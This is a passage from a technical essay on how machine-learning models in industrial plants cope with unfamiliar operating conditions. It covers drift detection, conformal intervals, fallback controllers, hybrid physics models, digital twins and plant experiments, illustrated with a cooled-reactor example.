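Detectors also raise alarms about harmless changes. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*, studied this in cold rolling, where a mill squeezes steel strip to its final thickness. Their data came from a simulator based on measurements from a Polish steel company. The first 8,000 of the 10,000 samples were from the mill's main product, followed by 500 from a second product, 500 from the second product while a bearing was failing, and 500 from each of two more products.

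They trained four standard detectors, including an autoencoder, on the main product. All four tended to flag the new products as well as the failure, as one should expect, since detectors of this kind register only that the data have changed. Jensen and colleagues describe the same problem in machines whose speed or load varies. They predict the readings of each type of sensor from the others and let the alarm limit adjust to current conditions, which improved detection most under the least familiar conditions. The obvious risk is that the limit may also adjust to a fault that develops slowly.

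Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues instead examined how a model used its inputs. Their program detected changes 10 to 50 samples late, then adapted a fault classifier to the new data and calculated how much each sensor contributed to the classifier's output. The contributions of motor current and torque at the affected rolls changed little for the new products but shifted clearly for the failing bearing. An operator makes the final decision, because an automatic test on the contributions also flagged torque at two healthy sets of rolls.

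This aid is promising, but it has been tested on only one simulated failure. It needs some samples from the new conditions already labelled as normal or faulty, and an expert who knows which sensors matter. Checking the production schedule would have been a simpler way to tell a product change from a failing bearing, because the strip's thickness and width changed with each new product but not when the bearing began to fail. That check would not help if a bearing failed just as the product changed.

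### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction attaches a margin of error to every prediction without judging whether the case is familiar. Suppose a model forecasts the reactor's temperature and an engineer has 99 past readings that were not used to fit it. The engineer sorts the model's errors on those readings by size, ignoring their signs. If the next reading resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors. If that old error is 1.2 °C, a forecast of 80 °C becomes an interval from 78.8 to 81.2 °C.

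The guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one, and does not require errors to follow a bell curve. It assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases would be equally likely in any order. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) interprets this as a stable process that is under control.

The 90% is also an average over all cases. If one day in ten brings strong feed, the intervals could contain the true temperature 95% of the time on mild days and only 45% of the time on strong ones. If strong feed then started coming every other day, the overall figure would fall to 70%, even though the reactor and the model had not changed.

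A weighted version can correct for this kind of covariate shift. It weights each old error by how common its conditions are now divided by how common they were before. Strong-feed days, which rose from 10% to 50%, get a weight of 5, and mild days get about 0.56. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target of 90%. After an artificial shift in the inputs, ordinary intervals contained 82.2% of the true values and weighted intervals contained 90.8%.

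That test used the exact weights, but a plant has to estimate them. Weighting also reduces the amount of useful data, which is commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each reading. In the feed example, 100 old readings count as about 36.

More seriously, the method cannot give weight to conditions that never occurred. If the reactor has never had a load of 210 kilowatts, there are no errors at that load to weight more heavily, and the correct interval becomes infinitely wide. Weighting also cannot correct for concept drift. If deposits form on the cooling surface, the same loads and flows may occur as often as before, so all the weights stay at 1 and the interval is still 78.8 to 81.2, even though the tank settles at 95.

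Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured how much these limits matter in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, which compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. The methods were meant to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. In the hardest test, the new cases included older concrete and faster ships than any in the training data, and a jet-engine fault that did not appear there. For the 11 methods that always return a finite interval, the intervals contained the true value only 40 to 75% of the time on average, and none of these methods was consistently better than the others.

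The models failed in different ways because they extrapolate differently. Intervals from tree-based models stopped changing at the edge of the data. Gaussian processes could reach full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the predicted quantity. Ensembles ranked predictions roughly correctly by reliability but made all the error margins too small. An engineer could therefore use an ensemble to decide which cases to check first, but not whether a particular case is safe.

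The twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gave no finite interval for 85% of the hardest cases, and for 98% of those that went beyond the range of the data. When it did give one, its coverage was usually near the target, but it was only 67% for the few concrete samples that got a finite interval. Giving no finite interval was mostly right, since the old data contained almost no information about these cases, but it means somebody needs another way to decide.

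### When can detection be learned at all?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no detector can work in every situation, so the poor results may not just mean that nobody has found the right one yet. They call detection learnable if a procedure that receives only familiar data approaches the best achievable error as the data grow, for every kind of unfamiliar data in an agreed set of possibilities.

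If that set includes everything, detection is not learnable. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar cases can overlap. A clean reactor on strong feed and a fouled reactor on ordinary feed might both run at 84 °C. The best rule for such readings depends on how common fouling is, and a record of clean operation does not contain that number. Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable, because any finite record has gaps where an unfamiliar state could lie.

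Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful, although they also extend an impossibility result to disprove one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. They show that detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar cases always lie at least some known distance from familiar ones. The detector can then accept every reading within that distance of a recorded one and reject the rest. With enough data, it will accept nearly all readings from normal operation. Detection is also learnable without this minimum distance if the distributions are smooth enough and familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap.

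For a plant, someone who knows the equipment has to supply the assumption about distance. It is reasonable for a sensor that suddenly reads zero, but false for deposits, which build up from a clean surface through states that are almost normal.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

A separate objection applies to detectors that use the internals of a model trained for another task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such detectors measure whether an input has unusual features or leaves the model unsure which label to choose, not whether it comes from outside the training data. A network that learned to distinguish trucks from cars may confidently label a dog a truck, because it never needed to learn the features that set dogs apart.

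In one of their tests, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks received pictures of dogs. A distance-based detector ranked a random dog as stranger than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors based on the model's confidence, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over 14 networks and several kinds of unfamiliar image.

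The usual improvements did not remove the problem. An ensemble's members agree more as familiar data accumulate, so with unlimited data they would hardly disagree, even on unfamiliar inputs. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers helped it detect most other outliers, but lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects that looked different. Larger networks did better, but in the hardest test even the largest had no features that fully separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

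Part of the reply is that some bad results come from bad tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced a detector's score of 33%, worse than guessing, to a mistake in the test. The supposedly unfamiliar documents were memos, and the model had trained on memos. Retraining it without memos raised the score to 91%. But Balachandran's corrected tests also support Li and colleagues. A classifier given labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar documents could use the detectors' signals to tell the two apart almost perfectly. Some detectors without such examples came fairly close, but none matched the classifier.

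The more important reply for industry is that predictions about unfamiliar material are not necessarily wrong. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict material properties such as stiffness. Each of its 264 tests held out one group, such as carbides or cubic crystals, as the unfamiliar material. The best detector averaged 53%. But the networks' predictions were worse for the held-out group in only 153 of the tests, so in the other 111 an alarm would have warned of a problem that wasn't there. Where predictions did get worse, detectors based on distance or density worked better the more the predictions worsened.

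Such a detector is still a weak tool. When Yu and colleagues started by discarding the predictions that a detector flagged, they got 14 to 37% of the benefit of starting with the worst predictions. However, all these detectors examined the networks' internal features. A carbide is easy to recognise from its chemical formula, so a simple check on the input would have found what the detectors missed. The two-sensor test for the reactor also checks the input directly, using raw readings, so it does not depend on what a model learned, but it is hard to choose which readings to include.

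Detecting that inputs have changed also reveals little about how much the predictions have worsened. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests found a shift in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from less than 1% to more than 70% and was almost unrelated to the size of the measured shift. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) likewise reports that methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at predicting a model's mistakes. An engineer who wants to know whether to trust a prediction should therefore test how well detectors predict the model's mistakes, using whatever mistakes are on record.

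### Refusing, limiting and falling back

The safest response to an alarm depends on what the model does. A model that only advises can decline to answer, and its users lose whatever the advice would have been worth. A controller can't abstain in this way, because leaving the coolant valve in its current position is also a decision.

Engineers can also limit what the controller may do, as they did in the Trane building trials. This precaution works whether or not a detector raises an alarm. Suppose the reactor's controller may not set the flow more than 5 litres a minute below what the heat equation requires. At any load from 120 to 180 kilowatts, the worst permitted setting then leads to about 89 °C, whatever the model outputs. Such limits also rule out any better settings that lie beyond them, and they depend on the engineers' knowledge of the system being correct. If deposits formed on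 the cooling surface, for example, the tank could exceed 89 °C even with the limit in place.

A stronger measure is a simpler, better understood fallback controller that takes over when the learned one is not trusted. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the standard arrangement, in which the complicated controller runs the plant only while the simple one could still recover from the plant's current state. For the reactor, the fallback might just open the coolant valve fully.

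The timing of the switch matters because a hotter mixture usually reacts faster, so above some temperature even full cooling can't remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it. If that temperature is 95 °C, the tank is warming by one degree a minute, and the extra coolant takes five minutes to act, the switch must happen by 90 °C. A simple temperature limit can trigger it. Because novelty detectors are unreliable, a limit on the dangerous quantity itself is usually a better trigger, if that quantity can be measured in time.

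The fallback also works only under certain conditions. With a clean cooling surface and a load of 180 kilowatts, full coolant flow brings the tank to 80 °C. When deposits have reduced k to 0.04, full flow brings it only to 95 °C, which is already the point of no return. The deposits that made the learned model wrong have also made the fallback ineffective, so the plant needs a further step that does not depend on the cooling surface, such as cutting the feed.

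### Handing over to a person

When neither controller can cope, the system calls an operator. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is a weak last resort. Designers automate the tasks they understand, which leaves the hardest ones to the operator. Operators keep their skill by using it, but in an automated plant they mostly watch, and people are bad at watching for rare events. After some years, an experienced operator may have lost that skill, and has to take over only when something unusual has gone wrong.

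Bainbridge also noticed that operators of manually run plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A sudden handover allows no time for this. The automatic controller may also have kept adding coolant to compensate for deposits, so that the first alarm comes when there is no more to add.

Later experiments support much of this, though most of them involve vehicles. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. Drivers responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which fits Bainbridge's point about recent practice. But in a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), *Transition to manual*, drivers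 needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled.

Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots still handled the controls fairly well despite years of automation. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. If the same is true of plant operators, they may be slow to work out that the coolant is too warm, even though they will still know how to turn the valve.

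There is more recent evidence of lost skill in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. The result is still worrying, because the doctors were experienced specialists and the comparison covered only a few months.

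Bainbridge recommended regular practice, either on a simulator or by running the plant manually for a short period each shift, and displays that help the operator follow what the automation is doing. A detector can contribute to those displays. An alarm that reads "coolant flow unusually low for this heat load" is more useful to the operator than a D² of 90 because it suggests where to start. Practice is harder to justify to a plant manager because operators need their manual skills less often as the automation improves.

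## What can physics, simulators and records from elsewhere add?

Alarms and fallback controllers limit the damage when a plant operates outside the conditions in its record, but they don't show how it will behave. That knowledge has to come from outside the record, and engineers look for it mainly in physical laws, simulators and the records of other machines.

### An equation with a learned correction

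A hybrid model combines physical equations with parts fitted to data. The simplest form is

prediction = physical equation + learned correction

For the cooled reactor, the physical part is the equation for the steady temperature, 20 + Q/(kF), where Q is the heat load, F is the coolant flow and k is the heat-transfer coefficient. Suppose the engineer uses k = 0.05, but a thin permanent film on the cooling surface makes the true value 0.048. The operators always set the flow to a third of the load. The equation gives 80 °C for every entry in the record, but the tank settles at 82.5 °C, so the learned correction is 2.5 degrees.

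A load of 180 kilowatts with a flow of 40 litres a minute is not in the record. At that setting the tank would settle at 113.75 °C. The equation predicts 110 °C, and the hybrid predicts 112.5 °C because it adds a correction of 2.5 degrees when it should add 3.75. A purely learned model, fitted to a record in which the tank was always at 82.5 °C, could easily predict 82.5 °C again. Nearly all of the hybrid's advantage over the learned model comes from the equation, because heat flows by the same law whether or not the operators have tried that combination.

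A learned factor multiplying k in the equation would have given exactly 113.75. But the record would look the same if k really were 0.05 and the coolant arrived at 22.5 °C instead of 20, and then adding 2.5 degrees would be right. Someone who knows the plant has to choose whether the correction should multiply k or add a constant. A neural network makes the problem worse, because it can match the 2.5 degrees throughout the record and output almost anything outside it.

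The equation also leaves out the fact that hotter mixtures usually react faster. A record in which the tank stays at 82.5 °C can't show this effect, so a correction fitted to that record can't include it either. At 110 °C, the effect could determine whether the tank settles at all.

*Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes equations with unknown parameters from equations with missing terms. For example, a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, and the unknown parameter is a coefficient that engineers can estimate from measurements of that fan. The heat equation for a server room may be missing a term for sunlight through a window. A learned correction can make up for that, at least in the seasons the record covers.

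### Hard and soft constraints

Engineers can also build a physical law into a model so that no parameter values can break it. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, a 2025 review, contrasts this with adding the law as a penalty during training. To build in a mass balance, the program can use a network to predict the fraction X of the raw material that has reacted and set the remaining fraction to 1 − X, so the two always add up to the original amount. For energy, the program can use the reactor's heat balance equation and use the network only to predict the rate at which heat passes into the coolant.

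A hard constraint that makes a network conserve energy rules out some errors but not others. Energy is conserved at any rate of cooling, so the network can still give the wrong rate.

A penalty is a soft constraint, which the model can violate at a cost. In a very simple version, the fitting procedure chooses the predicted temperature T that minimises

(T − measured)² + λ · (T − equation)²

where λ sets the weight of the physics. The answer is (measured + λ · equation)/(1 + λ). Suppose deposits have raised the tank to 95 °C while the equation still gives 80. The prediction is 93.6 with λ = 0.1, 87.5 with λ = 1, and 81.4 with λ = 10. If there is no measurement for some condition, the first term disappears and the prediction is the equation's 80 °C, however small λ is. An engineer who tunes λ on familiar conditions has therefore not tested the equation where the model will depend on it most.

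*Modeling Batch Crystallization under Uncertainty Using Physics-informed Machine Learning* (Nai, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in simulated batches of paracetamol crystallising from a cooling solution. The researchers deliberately made the model's solubility curve wrong by 10%. With 60 training runs, a moderate physics weight of 1 to 10 still cut the test error by more than a factor of ten compared with a purely learned model, because the equations for how crystals form and grow helped more than the faulty curve hurt. Weights above 10 made the predictions worse again, and at 1,000 they visibly departed from the test data. The test runs came from the same ranges of conditions as the training runs, so the measurements could correct the faulty curve, but they would not have corrected it outside those ranges.

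*Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) notes that most methods of this type assume the equations are accurate. It proposes learning a correction to the equation itself, which reduced errors in four groups of simulated problems.

### Hybrid models outside their training range

The most favourable results come from simulations in which the equations are known to be right. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) models a batch reaction that turns small molecules into a polymer. The hybrid model keeps the mass balance and the known effect of temperature on reaction speed, and uses a neural network only for the concentration of radicals, the short-lived molecules that drive the reaction.

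Almanasreh and colleagues trained their hybrid model on two noisy batches at 55 or 60 °C, each with 25 measurements, and tested it on a different recipe at 70 °C. The typical error in the fraction reacted was 0.013, compared with 0.31 and 0.68 for two purely learned models. But the comparison strongly favored the hybrid. The two training batches also differed in four starting concentrations, so the learned models had no way to isolate the effect of temperature, and the simulator that produced the data used the same physics as the hybrid. The researchers acknowledge that real reactors add disturbances and effects missing from the equations.

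Results from real equipment are less one-sided. *Evaluating Extrapolation of Modular Hybrid Process Models for Pilot-Scale Batch Separation Processes* (Villumsen, Huusom and colleagues, 2026) uses data from seven batches of citric acid in a pilot plant at the Technical University of Denmark. Operators boil off water under vacuum until crystals form. They adjust the steam, vacuum and stirring throughout to stop the tank from foaming over, and no two batches follow the same course.

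The physical model has one formula for evaporation and another for the heat supplied by the steam. The researchers multiplied these formulas by learned factors, replaced parts of them with fitted curves, or replaced them entirely with a neural network. They held out one whole batch at a time, so a model could not use the first half of a batch to predict the second. The errors in the table combine temperature and mass on a common scale.

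| Model | Error on training batches | Error on held-out batches | Spread between held-out batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 2.77 | 3.32 | 1.01 |
| Physics with published citric acid constants | 4.82 | 3.42 | 1.09 |
| Linear correction | 1.85 | 1.88 | 0.61 |
| Neural correction | 1.79 | 2.27 | 1.96 |
| Fitted curves inside the formulas | 2.33 | 13.4 | 2.49 |
| Neural network in place of the formulas | 1.20 | 2.91 | 2.77 |

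The network that replaced the formulas fitted the training batches best but did much worse on new ones. The linear correction did about equally well on both. Its lead over the neural correction could be partly luck, because there were only seven batches and the spread was so large. But the linear correction was also much steadier, which matters to an operator who has to decide when to intervene.

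More detailed physics made the fit worse in this case. The baseline used vapour-pressure constants for pure water, while the more detailed version used published values for citric acid solutions and corrected for how such solutions evaporate. The most likely explanation is that the water constants happened to compensate for something else the equations left out.

The gain in practice was also modest. The physical model predicted when crystals would appear with a typical error of 8.6 minutes, and the linear hybrid reduced this to 6.7 minutes. In one batch, crystals formed late, at an unusually low temperature, and the assumed threshold for crystallisation did not hold.

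Floods are another case in which the physical part added little. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) studied 531 US rivers. They trained their models only on years without a flood of the size expected about once in five years, then tested them on years with one. The LSTM, the kind of network whose forecasts have a ceiling, had a median score of 0.75 over the whole test period. A hybrid of an LSTM and a simple water-storage model scored 0.71, and the storage model alone scored 0.64.

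The LSTM and the hybrid did about equally well on floods rarer than one in 25 years. Changing a network's random starting values made more difference than switching between the two models. The hybrid could produce higher peaks, but for the rarest floods every model's typical error was close to 60%. This result is less favourable to hybrids than Yang and colleagues' hourly US comparison. The hybrid's storage model conserves water but assumes, for example, that outflow is proportional to the amount stored. If that rule is too simple, the hybrid can predict higher peaks and still get them wrong.

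Such tests are rare because they need measurements from outside the training range, which *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) describes as scarce for real engineering systems. Researchers sometimes judge a model's predictions outside that range by whether they look reasonable. In *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026), hybrid and purely learned models of a ship's engine power differed by less than 1% of maximum power on ordinary tests. Outside the training range, the hybrids gave smoother and more physically sensible curves. That is a good reason to prefer them, but their predictions there could still be inaccurate.

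### Filling gaps with a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular plant that engineers update to match measurements from that plant. They can run it under conditions in which the plant has rarely or never operated, then add the results to the training data.

*Enhancing Extrapolation Capabilities of a Data-Driven Prediction Model* (Blum, Pottmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for air separation units, which cool air until it liquefies and distil it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. A controller for such a plant needs to predict the effect of each adjustment. Detailed physical models are often too slow for this, while a neural network is fast but unreliable where the plant has little data. Blum and colleagues therefore trained a network on the plant's history and on simulated data from operating conditions that the history covered poorly. Their conference abstract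 lists expected benefits but no measured ones. One expected benefit is that new plants could run well while they still had little history.

For the reactor, the twin could supply the missing combinations of load and flow, and a network trained on them would no longer predict 80 °C for everything. But the network would also learn the twin's errors. If the twin uses k = 0.05 when the plant's true value is 0.045, then for a load of 180 and a flow of 40 it predicts 110 °C, while the plant would reach 120 °C. More simulated runs would only bring the network's prediction closer to 110 °C.

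Mixing real and simulated data can cause another error. The operators hold the real tank at 80 °C with more coolant than the twin would need, so for the same loads and flows the twin gives 74 °C. A network trained on real data inside the usual band and simulated data just outside it would learn that the tank cools by six degrees at the edge of the band, a drop that exists only in the training data.

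An engineer would find this mismatch by comparing the twin with the plant where both have data. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) makes this comparison for the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, using 47,186 records taken at ten-minute intervals over a year. In each of the three cooling loops, the twin's typical error was below 2.7% and its average error was within ±2.5%.

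That is a close match, but Frontier's pumps had run at fixed settings, about 200 kilograms of water a second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer. Jadhav and Liu calculate that this flow was 2.9 times the minimum needed for safe temperatures, and that reducing it could save 20.4% of the cooling system's energy. Much of that saving depends on flows well below the usual ones, so a year of agreement at the usual flows is only indirect evidence for the saving.

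One check is to vary the assumptions that cannot be tested against the record. In theory a pump's power rises with the cube of its flow, but in practice the exponent can be lower, and Jadhav and Liu repeated their calculation with exponents of 2, 2.5 and 3. Dividing the flow by 2.9 cuts pump power to 4% of the original with an exponent of 3, but only to 12% with an exponent of 2. A stricter check would be to calibrate the twin on the winter flow and test it on the summer flow, much as Villumsen and colleagues held out whole batches.

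Some plants do well without simulated training data. In *Data-Driven Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Air Separation Units* (2026), Krespach, Blum and colleagues report that a controller whose network learned only from plant history now runs several production plants at the gas company Linde. Every 30 seconds it predicts the next 90 minutes and chooses new settings. The team uses a twin in place of a real plant to develop and test controllers without disturbing production. The production plants often change their output, so their records probably contain the setpoint changes that make closed-loop data informative.

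Before training the controller, the engineers remove data from start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance, along with any values outside an accepted range. A separate system handles start-up and shutdown, and another uses process knowledge to set targets when output changes.

### Marking where a model applies

A controller can also encounter conditions that nobody simulated. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* (Bhadriraju, Kwon and Khan, 2023) describes a method for such conditions and demonstrates it on a stirred tank reactor whose temperature varies, much like ours.

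Their model comes from an algorithm called OASIS. It derives several simple models from historical data, each for different operating conditions, and trains a neural network on them so that the controller's model can adapt as new readings arrive. A support vector machine, a standard method for drawing boundaries in data, then marks the region where the model is reliable. The researchers test how far outside this region the controller still works by starting it from random points at various distances. They use the largest distance at which it still controls the process as a safety margin.

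Beyond the margin, the network's units level off, so the network's output stops responding to changes in its inputs. The method replaces the flat part of each affected unit's curve with a straight line. Suppose a unit follows the common S-shaped curve tanh, and its input never went above 2 in training. The unit outputs 0.96 at an input of 2 and would normally output 1.00 at 5. Extending the curve from 2 in a straight line, at the slope it has there, gives 1.18 at 5 instead, so the prediction keeps changing as conditions do.

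This is better than a flat output if the process continues in roughly the same direction, but it is still a guess, and it was a poor one on the reactor's cooling curve. The margin is better supported because it comes from trials, but those trials take place outside the region where the model is known to work. The simulator's errors affect any trials run on it, and running them on the real plant means experimenting with a controller that may fail.

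### Learning from other machines

Records from other machines may include faults that one machine has never had. Suppose a fault occurs about once in 100 machine-years. A single machine has about a 90% chance of running for ten years without it, while a fleet of 300 similar machines should log about three cases a year. A sister plant may also have let deposits build up until the coolant valve was fully open, which our reactor's crew never allows. AI weather models apparently drew on storms in other regions in a similar way when they forecast Dubai's rain.

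Pooling records cannot fill a gap that all of them share. If all 300 plants replace their pumps after twelve months, the combined record still contains no pump in its thirteenth month.

Differences between machines can also mislead a model trained on their pooled data. Suppose one reactor has a clean cooling surface and settles at 80 °C with a coolant flow of 50 litres a minute. Another has k = 0.04, so its operators use 60 litres a minute and it settles at 82.5 °C. Both have the same heat load. In the pooled data, higher coolant flow goes with a hotter tank, although increasing the flow would cool either tank. The model needs an input that distinguishes the reactors, such as the condition of the cooling surface.

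River forecasters routinely provide such inputs. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained one LSTM on all 531 rivers, giving it 27 fixed facts about each catchment's climate, terrain, vegetation and soil. Adding US rivers also raised the highest forecasts of Baste and colleagues' Swiss network, but they remained far below the largest floods in its training data.

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (2026) ran a small fleet test with 100 simulated jet engines that deteriorate until they fail. They fitted detectors to healthy data from 80 engines and tested them on the other 20, repeating this until every engine had been tested. A small neural network ranked a random reading from an engine's last 30 cycles as more abnormal than a random earlier one 96% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Healthy data from other engines was therefore enough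 to recognise wear in a new one. Real fleets would be harder, because these engines all came from the same simulator.

### Foundation models for time series

A time-series foundation model takes pooling much further. It is a large network trained on measurements from many unrelated sources, and users can apply it to a new series without first fitting it to that series (zero-shot use).

Wen and Chen compared three such models with simple ones fitted to the equipment being tested. The table shows how often each detector ranked a faulty example above a normal one. For the engines, "faulty" means the last 30 cycles. The pump test used sound recordings. The researchers inserted the faults in the electricity readings artificially.

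| Test | Best foundation model | Best fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated jet engines near failure | 73% | 96% |
| Faulty pumps | 55% | 69% |
| Artificial faults in building electricity readings | 72% | 70% |

On the engines and pumps, the foundation model MOMENT was clearly worse than much smaller models. This may be because MOMENT flags readings it can't reconstruct well, and a network that has learned to reconstruct many kinds of curve may reconstruct a failing engine's curve too, and so fail to flag it. MOMENT was also about 10,000 times the size of the small engine network and took about 45 times as long to process each reading.

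Forecasting went better, with Google's TimesFM 2.5 making the lowest errors in predicting the next hour's electricity use at 12 meters and beating models fitted to those meters. The meter data are public, so TimesFM's training data may include some of them. Fine-tuning the three foundation models, or using the larger versions of MOMENT and Chronos, might have given better results, but Wen and Chen tried neither.

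Other tests also give mixed results. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (2025) used demand data from four Huawei data centres that none of the models had trained on. Every foundation model did worse than both a regularly refitted linear model and a forecast that repeated the previous cycle. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, especially the newest, beat simple baselines on records of office and hospital procedures. Fine-tuning usually improved the forecasts further but sometimes made them worse.

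Newer models may be better, but the type of task probably also matters. Daily and weekly cycles look similar in many buildings and businesses, so a model can learn them from records of other sites, but whether a pump sounds wrong depends on how that particular pump normally sounds.

The reactor's engineer would therefore need a different source for each gap in the record. The heat equation is enough to estimate the temperature at a load of 210 kilowatts. Nobody would deliberately run the reactor at 110 °C, so the engineer needs a simulator to find out what happens there. The simulator must include the speed of the reaction, which someone has to measure in a laboratory first. Records from a sister plant may show how long deposits take to leave the valve fully open, if this has happened there. But none of these sources contains today's value of k for this tank.

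## What has to be learned by experiment and by updating the model?

Today's value of k has to be estimated from data on the tank itself. Informative data may take years to turn up by chance, because operators and controllers work mostly to keep the plant steady. Engineers therefore sometimes move the controls on purpose to produce such data. They also have to keep updating the model, since k will have changed again by next year.

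### Test moves on the reactor

Near its usual working point, the tank settled at T = 80 + 4d − 2u, where d and u are the steps by which the unlogged heat load and the coolant flow depart from normal. The timid operator followed u = d + e, which gave the fitted line the wrong sign. Now let a random number generator choose the small moves e, and log them. Substituting gives

T = 80 + 2d − 2e

The generator's output is independent of the load, so a line fitted to T against e has an average slope of −2, which is the true effect. Nobody has to measure the load or check the pipework for hidden connections.

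The unlogged load still adds noise, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the moves have standard deviation s and the engineer has n independent readings, the standard error of the slope is about 2/(s√n). Reaching a standard error of 0.1 °C per step takes 40,000 readings if s is 0.1 step and 1,600 if s is 0.5 step. The load changes slowly, so readings a minute apart are not independent. If the plant provides one independent reading an hour, the engineer needs more than four and a half years with the smaller moves and 67 days with the larger ones. Deposits could change k several times in four years, so an engineer whose moves are too small may never measure it.

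If the harm to production grows with the square of the temperature deviation, the experiment with larger moves does the same total harm as the one with smaller moves. The larger moves cause bigger deviations but end 25 times sooner, so the squared deviations add up to the same total.

Real plants also have limits, and near a limit the harm grows faster than that. The tank spends about 0.6% of the time above 85 °C with the small moves, roughly the same as before the experiment, and 1.3% with the larger moves. An engineer who finds that unacceptable could install a sensor to measure the load instead. If accounting for the load cut the noise to 0.2 °C, the experiment would need only 400 readings, even with the small moves.

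### Designed experiments and evolutionary operation

The simplest experiment changes the setting of one valve at random. Ronald Fisher's designed experiments change several settings in a planned pattern. For example, an engineer might try two coolant flows and two stirring speeds on a reactor, in all four combinations.

| | Slow stirring | Fast stirring |
|---|---|---|
| Low coolant flow | 83 °C | 82 °C |
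| High coolant flow | 80 °C | 77 °C |

Both comparisons use all four runs. On average, the extra coolant lowers the temperature by 4 degrees and faster stirring lowers it by 2. The table also shows that the extra coolant works better with faster stirring. Someone who tried each change separately, starting from 83 °C, would have predicted 79 °C for the two together, which is 2 degrees too high.

Fisher added precautions for conditions that change during an experiment. The engineer runs the combinations in random order, so that a drift in the feed is unlikely to coincide with one setting. The engineer also repeats runs to measure the noise, and compares runs within one batch of feed to remove differences between batches.

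Such experiments vary the settings over a reasonable range, which generally disrupts the normal process, according to a textbook chapter in O'Reilly's online library. George Box wanted a method that a factory could use without stopping production. In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) argued that a plant should produce both its product and information on how to improve it. There were too few technical specialists to do this work, so he gave it to the plant's own staff.

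In evolutionary operation, operators make very small changes to two or three settings, in a fixed pattern around the best conditions known so far. They repeat the pattern during normal production and keep running averages of the results. When the averages are clearly better in one direction, the operators move the centre of the pattern that way and begin again. Box reports that the best conditions for a full-scale process almost always differ somewhat from those found in small-scale trials, so there is usually room to improve the process.

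The method is slow. Suppose the yield varies by 2 percentage points from run to run, and a small change in temperature improves it by half a point. With the four-run pattern above, the improvement reaches twice its standard error after 64 cycles, or 256 runs. At four hours a run, finding this one modest improvement takes about six weeks. The delay is acceptable because the plant sells its product throughout. The method also finds only improvements close to current practice, and Box notes that it cannot go beyond what the basic design of the process allows.

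### Controllers that probe

A controller can also experiment for itself. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) cites the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum's observation that the best controllers for uncertain systems tend both to regulate and to experiment, a combination engineers call dual control.

Suppose a controller has to bring a tank from 84 °C to 80 °C and, according to the data, each step of coolant is equally likely to cool it by 1 degree or by 3. A controller that used the average of 2 degrees would add 2 steps. One that minimises the expected squared error would add only 1.6, because the uncertainty in the final temperature grows with the amount of coolant added. The tank then goes to either 82.4 or 79.2 °C, which shows how much each step cools it.

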